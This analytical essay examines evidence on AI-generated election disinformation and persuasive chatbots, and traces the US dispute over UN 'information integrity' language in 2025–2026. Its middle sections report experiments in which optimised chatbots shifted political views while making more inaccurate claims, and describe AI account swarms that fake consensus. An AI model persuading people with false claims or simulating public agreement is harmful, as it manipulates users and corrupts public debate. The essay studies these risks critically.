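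This was a commentary on existing research, written before anyone could observe generative AI in a major election year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in a database of elections worldwide compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

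One study of 78 cases of AI-generated election content found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not identify and punish them. Most of the deceptive items could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an editor or a voice actor. The study also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-made content. It concluded that political misinformation is driven mainly by demand, and that restricting AI would do little to reduce it.

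The database includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it would miss a successful secret operation. Counting items also doesn't measure how many people saw each one. The cost comparison is convincing for a single audio clip but not for a system that holds a million separate conversations, because such a system has no cheap human substitute.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay largely kept to their earlier view and argued that the 2024 elections supported it. The Brennan Center accepts that there is no evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed an election result that year, but it considers the damage to trust more important and expects the tactics used in 2024 to be only a beginning.

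One operation from 2026 doesn't fit either account well. Ahmed writes that OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The readers of those outlets had not gone looking for propaganda, so the argument from demand applies less to them. But human ghostwriters could have done the same work, though it would have cost more, and it is unknown how many readers believed the stories.

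### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

New evidence has most weakened the sceptics' claim that persuasion is difficult. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of a control group with those of participants who had discussed the position with a persuasive chatbot.

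The researchers then varied how they built and instructed the chatbots. Post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% gain turns a 10-point shift into one of about 15 points. The most persuasive configuration moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Personalisation added little, which supports Simon and his co-authors on that point.

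In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' attitudes to candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

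A real campaign's main obstacle is getting people to listen, and a paid experiment removes it. The participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine. Outside the laboratory, most people would have to choose such a conversation over everything else on their phones, and they would also hear from the other side. A shift on a scale also may not change a vote. If 50 means indifference between two candidates, someone who moves from 20 to 24 will probably vote as before.

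If a campaign persuaded 1% of ten million voters to talk with its chatbot, and 3% of those people switched sides, 3,000 votes would change and the margin would shift by 6,000. That would decide only a very close election. The total would grow quickly if people already used the same chatbot every day for other purposes, so the conduct of the large AI companies matters more than that of a minor propagandist.

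Coordinated AI agents might avoid the problem of getting people's attention. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), also in *Science*, Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues describe large groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, join online communities, learn their style and adjust their messages to the response. By making a fringe opinion look popular, such accounts could influence people without winning any argument, because people often judge what is normal by what others around them seem to think. The mechanism is plausible, but the article is a policy paper that proposes defences and did not test how far a swarm shifts opinion in a real community.

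### The AI Panel's findings

The UN's AI Panel had this research available when it published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, ahead of a full report that the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the Panel warns that AI can "erode the shared reality" on which public debate depends. It distinguishes three processes:

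- **Epistemic erosion** is a gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.
- **The liar's dividend** is the advantage a dishonest person gains because deepfakes exist, since real evidence becomes easier to deny.
- **Synthetic consensus** is the appearance of broad public agreement that AI-generated content creates where none exists.

The liar's dividend is the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, as when a minister calls real evidence of bribery an AI forgery. The best direct evidence for it is a set of survey experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025), which the Panel cites. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when the scandal was reported in text, but the tactic largely failed against video, where deepfakes would be expected to help it most.

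The Panel repeats the 51% and 27% persuasion figures from *Science*. It adds that raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from optimised models to be likely misinformation, and that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. The Panel also writes that one model shifted "opposition voters" by up to 25 points. This appears to be the *Science* result for people who initially disagreed, but they were rating policy positions, not choosing between candidates.

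The Panel's cited source does not support its strongest statement about elections. The Panel writes that there are documented cases of elections "being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes targeting candidates", and cites the same Brennan Center analysis that found no quantifiable effect on outcomes. That analysis opens by saying that AI "didn't disrupt the 2024 election". It describes viral deepfakes in the United States, India and Brazil and raises concerns about their effect on trust, but documents no election that deepfakes heavily influenced.

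The Panel is more careful elsewhere in the same document. In a box on elections, it reports 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and notes that experts disagree about AI's role in recent cases. One case is Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. But the evidence in the box concerns a platform's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed test accounts one candidate's content several times more often than a rival's. The platform disputes this. The same question about the algorithm would arise even if none of the videos had been made with AI.

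At least one other citation is wrong. The Panel supports its claim that synthetic media erode the public's ability to recognise authentic content by citing a paper on whether code-writing models memorise their training data. This looks like a numbering error, and it doesn't make the claim false. But governments will cite the Panel as the UN's scientific authority on AI, and critics can easily use such mistakes against it.

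The United Nations Panel's view of regulation depends less on the disputed claims. Although the Panel may not prescribe policy, it calls a move from moderating content to governing the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required". This would cover how systems are designed to target people, amplify material and influence behaviour. Such rules, like the transparency duties Khan favours, could avoid requiring officials to decide what is true. But they would need to define "manipulation" narrowly, or a government could apply the word to any chatbot that argued against it.

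States can also influence AI systems directly. The Panel cites a 37-country study that found language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because the training data includes state media. This complicates the Secretariat's request that developers train on "reliable" sources, since a government that controls its media will have its own view of which sources are reliable.

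The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a second international assessment, is more restrained than the AI Panel about what has already happened. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, also chairs the report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs in experiments. They write that the use of AI for manipulation in the real world is documented but not yet widespread, and that it may grow. Kapoor belonged to the report's writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although neither necessarily endorses every conclusion. Their assessment fits the experiments and the record of 2024 better than the Panel's sentence about heavily influenced elections does.

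### Public opinion

The public is more worried about AI-generated disinformation than the evidence from elections would suggest. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of US adults were extremely or very concerned that people or organisations seeking to influence the presidential election would use AI to create and spread fake or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned.

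International surveys usually ask about false information in general. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 72% of people called the spread of false information online a major threat to their country. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 73% of respondents both in the United States and across the African countries surveyed said they were concerned about "what is real and what is fake" in online news, compared with 46% in Western Europe.

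Americans are divided over whether the government should act against false information online. Pew has asked them whether the US government should restrict it, even if this limits people's freedom to publish and access information, or whether that freedom should be protected, even if false information spreads. In 2023, 55% chose restriction, including 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. By early 2025 the total had fallen to 51%, mainly because support fell among Democrats. Because respondents had to choose between restriction and free expression, the results do not show how many would support the measures in the UN texts that restrict little or no speech, such as labels on AI-generated media and access to data for researchers.

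## The American reversal and the dispute at the UN, January 2025 to December 2026

In 2023, House Republicans began investigating whether the US government had been restricting speech online. Meanwhile, the Biden administration backed the Global Declaration and then the General Assembly's first AI resolution. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration considered some of the language the US had supported a threat to free speech.

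### The "censorship industrial complex" and its critics

In March 2023 the journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger told a House subcommittee that a "censorship industrial complex" had grown up in the United States. They meant a network of federal agencies, universities, non-profit groups and technology companies. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing lawful speech, but it doesn't stop a private platform from deleting a post. According to this argument, officials got around the Constitution by reporting posts to platforms, either directly or through researchers, and the platforms complied because they feared regulation.

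The subcommittee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, obtained emails between officials and companies. The best evidence for the charge comes from the pandemic, when White House staff repeatedly pressed Facebook to act against posts about vaccines. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Jordan that this pressure had been wrong, but that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own.

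The case against the researchers is weaker. Jordan's investigators concentrated on the Election Integrity Partnership, in which Stanford University, the University of Washington and two other organisations tracked false claims about the 2020 vote. The partnership reported 4,832 web addresses to platforms, which labelled, removed or blocked about 35% of them. Its members replied that they had no power over the platforms and that the platforms ignored most of their reports. Critics said the partnership had censored 22 million tweets, but its members said this was the number they had collected for study. Trump's own administration was also running the federal government in 2020. But platforms may give more weight to a report from a researcher who works closely with officials than to one from an ordinary user, and they may have felt pressure to act even though they were free to refuse.

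The Supreme Court could have settled part of this in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users wanted an injunction to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts. On 26 June 2024 the Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an injunction, they had to show that a particular official would probably cause a platform to restrict their posts in future. They could not show this, partly because platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun doing so before some of the officials' contacts with them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that many of the trial judge's factual findings appeared clearly wrong.

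In *Murthy*, the Court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment, so the ruling neither confirmed nor refuted the critics' account of what happened. Three dissenting justices thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and a strong case. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, all nine justices had agreed with the principle behind the critics' complaint, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

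### Extending the charge to Europe and the UN

In July 2025 the US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, published a staff report that accused the EU of using its Digital Services Act to censor Americans. The committee's staff argued that platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so a European demand can lead a platform to remove an American's post. The European Commission replied that the Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. This is true, but the Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to civic debate, which can arise from lawful speech. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover may remove too much. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data,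 none of which concerned the removal of posts.

C-Fam, a conservative American group that lobbies at the UN, makes the same charge against the UN. It calls the Pact for the Future, the Global Digital Compact and a resolution on human rights and digital technologies vehicles for "international censorship programs". It argues that content moderation, fact-checking and cutting off advertising money together suppress views on migration, climate and gender, and that the UN is spreading policies the Biden administration used at home. It wrongly dates the platforms' bans on Trump to January 2020 and attributes them to Biden-era policies. The bans came in January 2021, about two weeks before Biden took office.

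C-Fam's complaint about advertising has more substance, because the Global Principles say advertisers may use lists of outlets to favour or avoid. The Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that compiles such lists, had placed several conservative American news sites among the riskiest. An outlet can lose income this way without a court or regulator examining what it published. But the Global Principles do not require anyone to use a list, and private advertisers have always chosen where to spend their money.

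### What Washington changed

The Trump administration turned the domestic argument into policy within a year:

- **20 January 2025:** Trump signed an executive order that forbids federal officials to use public resources to abridge Americans' lawful speech. He also ordered an investigation of the previous administration's conduct.
- **16 April 2025:** Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. It had replaced the Global Engagement Center, whose mandate Congress allowed to lapse in December 2024.
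- **28 May 2025:** Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who take part in censoring speech that US law protects.
- **23 July 2025:** In its AI Action Plan, the White House directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, which companies use voluntarily.
- **23 December 2025:** The State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, and leaders of three groups that work on online hate or disinformation, including the Global Disinformation Index.
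- **7 January 2026:** Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. One was the Freedom Online Coalition, which Washington had chaired in 2023.

The executive order addresses officials pressuring platforms, a problem that *Murthy* left unresolved. The later measures go further. The office Rubio closed existed to expose foreign propaganda, although he accused it of silencing Americans. The visa bans punish people for advocacy and for making laws in their own countries. The Global Disinformation Index called the bans government censorship, and Breton pointed out that all 27 EU member states had supported the Act.

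### The vote on human rights and digital technologies

The dispute reached a UN vote in November 2025, over the resolution on human rights and digital technologies that C-Fam had criticised. An earlier version, the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), had passed without a vote. In its *Contribution to the United Nations General Assembly (UNGA) upcoming updates* (2025), the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales welcomed the chance to help revise the resolution.

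The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, adopted the new version by 169 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. According to C-Fam, the United States, Argentina and Paraguay voted against it. A US diplomat objected to "frameworks that undermine state sovereignty and undermine free speech" and to a centralised model of AI regulation, while the EU defended the text as safeguarding human rights. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which also reports 169 votes in favour, welcomed the result.

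C-Fam overstates what the resolution says. It says the resolution "endorses" the Global Principles, but the Assembly only took note of them, a phrase that in UN usage signals neither approval nor disapproval. C-Fam also claims that the Assembly gave the Secretary-General and other UN bodies authority over censorship policy for the whole world and all private companies. The Assembly cannot give them that authority, because its resolutions do not bind companies.

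C-Fam also claims that states must adopt "censorship laws", but the passage it quotes gives them a responsibility to "counter the dissemination of disinformation". The description is inaccurate, because a government could meet that responsibility by publishing accurate vaccine data. The concern is still reasonable, since a government could also cite the phrase when prosecuting a journalist for false news.

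The resolution also contains protections for speech that C-Fam leaves out. Mangalanandan (2025), in *Explanation of Position on the resolution “Promotion and protection of human rights”*, recorded India's reservation about the resolution's "unequivocal condemnation of internet shutdowns" and argued that the text ignored the circumstances in which states decide to impose them. That condemnation would be of little use to a government that wanted UN cover for censorship.

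A US "no" in 2025 was weak evidence of a specific objection to the words on disinformation, because the United States was voting against many resolutions. The US mission's end-of-session statement, reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), lists at least 38 that Washington refused to negotiate and then opposed. The mission described these votes as a rejection of "performative" resolutions and not necessarily of their aims. The UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records another lopsided vote that month, 174 to 2, in which only the United States and Argentina opposed a routine resolution about technology for development. The reasons that American diplomats gave are more informative than the vote itself.

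### Paragraph 91 and the 2025 summit review

The clearest record of what Washington wanted comes from the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Member states spent the second half of 2025 negotiating the review's text. Paragraph 91 of the *Zero Draft* from UN DESA, the UN department that supported the talks, would commit states to promoting information integrity and cooperating against disinformation.

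The United States sent back edits in October, and UN DESA published the file. Deleted and inserted words run together in it, so the American wording below was reconstructed by comparing the file with the zero draft. The last column shows paragraph 78 of resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

| Part of the paragraph | Zero draft | US edits | Adopted resolution |
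|---|---|---|---|
| What technology can facilitate | "manipulation of and interference with information" | "fraud and digital exploitation" | as in the zero draft |
| What states will do together | "promote information integrity, tolerance and respect" and protect "the integrity of democratic processes" | "prevent fraud and exploitation" | as in the zero draft |
| The challenge for cooperation | "misinformation and disinformation and hate speech online" | "exploitation" | as in the zero draft |
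| The risk to reduce | "information manipulation" | "fraud" | as in the zero draft |

The American wording has an advantage because fraud is a familiar legal idea that usually requires a deception and a victim who loses something by it. A prosecutor must therefore prove more than that a statement was false. Fraud covers using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner into sending money, but not a newspaper's mistaken report about a minister.

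The substitution also has drawbacks. It removes the promise to protect democratic processes. A fake message that a polling station has closed may not count as fraud, because it takes nobody's money. "Digital exploitation" is no better defined than "disinformation". The edits also wouldn't have stopped the minister in the earlier bribery example, who could accuse the website of fraud instead of disinformation.

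A narrower rule can still cover some election deception. After the robocalls that imitated Biden in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission fined the organiser $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID information, so it did not need to define disinformation.

Paragraph 91 kept its wording, but other passages changed. The zero draft listed misinformation and disinformation among the online harms that states should urgently counter. Both were still on the list in the fourth revision of 13 December (UN DESA, 2025), but the text the Assembly adopted four days later omitted them and kept hate speech. The zero draft's section on AI also acknowledged concerns about AI's effect on information integrity, but the adopted section has no such sentence. These cuts suited Washington, though the drafts don't show who asked for them.

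Negotiators also removed protections for free expression. The zero draft urged states to refrain from "online censorship", but the text adopted by the UN General Assembly kept only the references to internet shutdowns and measures that target access. Negotiators cut the reference to necessity, proportionality and legality, the core of the three-part test, from a passage on lawful limits to rights. The test still binds states that have ratified the Covenant, and the resolution reaffirms the right to free expression. But people who fear misuse of paragraph 78 can fairly complain that the final text still identifies disinformation as a problem after dropping the mention of censorship.

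### Four kinds of objection

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 17 December 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly*, 2025). Delegations then said in their explanations of position what they did not accept.

According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the American delegate said that Washington had not called a vote but had serious reservations about any text that legitimised international governance of the internet. The delegate opposed the references to the Compact and the AI Panel, and expressed concern about "references to disinformation, misinformation, and hate speech". The transcript also quotes the delegate as saying that "even audio speech" deserves protection, which is almost certainly a mishearing of "odious speech". An American diplomat had used that phrase a month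 earlier in a statement on a resolution about racism, published as the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Vote for UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolution* (2025).

The delegate also gave the American legal view that the resolution neither creates nor changes any state's rights or obligations. This is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that UN texts impose a censorship regime. The remaining American worry must be that repeated UN language makes restrictions look respectable and gives governments something to cite.

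Argentina, under President Javier Milei, took a similar position. According to Digital Watch, its delegate distanced the country from the Compact, the Pact for the Future, the UN's development agenda, and the wording on misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. The delegate argued that this wording was outside the summit's mandate and rejected governance that limits national sovereignty.

Russia objected on different grounds. Its delegate called information integrity a controversial concept, promoted "without the consent of member states", and said Russia would not be bound by paragraph 78 or by the paragraph before it, on independent media. States had accepted the concept in the Compact without a vote, which weakens the complaint about consent. The objection does show that Russia, which has its own doctrine of international information security, doesn't regard information integrity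 as a useful cover for state control.

Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "the absence of a clear approach to misinformation and disinformation" in the text and described both as threats to social cohesion, public trust and democratic systems. India separately wanted stronger language against the misuse of online anonymity.

These demands are the best support for the American concern. "Social cohesion" is the kind of broad aim found in false-news laws, and a government could use a rule against anonymity to find its critics. The demands show that many governments would read a stronger UN commitment as support for action against content, whatever European sponsors intended. They aren't evidence of bad faith, since many members of the Group face real harm from false rumours and have little influence over foreign platforms.

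Defenders answer that the UN texts tie any action to human rights law. As with the Compact, that law protects people only where independent courts can apply it. Iran dissociated itself from the human rights section and said it was not committed to anything that conflicted with its national laws, naming the paragraph on internet shutdowns. The safeguards do little there, but a government like Iran's already censors under its own laws and gains little from the UN's vocabulary. The danger is greatest where a government wants international approval and its courts are weak.

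### From information integrity to AI governance as a whole

In 2026 Washington's main objection moved beyond disinformation to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

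That month the General Assembly appointed the AI Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel's terms of reference do not mention disinformation, so the censorship argument cannot explain the American vote by itself. Removing information integrity from the UN's AI agenda would probably not have brought the United States back to it.

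The American absence also limited what the UN's human rights bodies could offer. Trump ended US participation in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, so the United States had no part in the Council's July 2026 resolution reaffirming the three-part test. A government worried about censorship had good reason to support that protection, which the summit review had weakened in December 2025.

The first AI Dialogue met in Geneva the same month. Governments that want information integrity among the "common understandings" due in 2027 now have two precedents. In the Third Committee, sponsors accepted a vote, kept their language on disinformation and won by 169 to 3. In the summit review, negotiators kept consensus and the main paragraph but gave up some references to disinformation and some safeguards against censorship.
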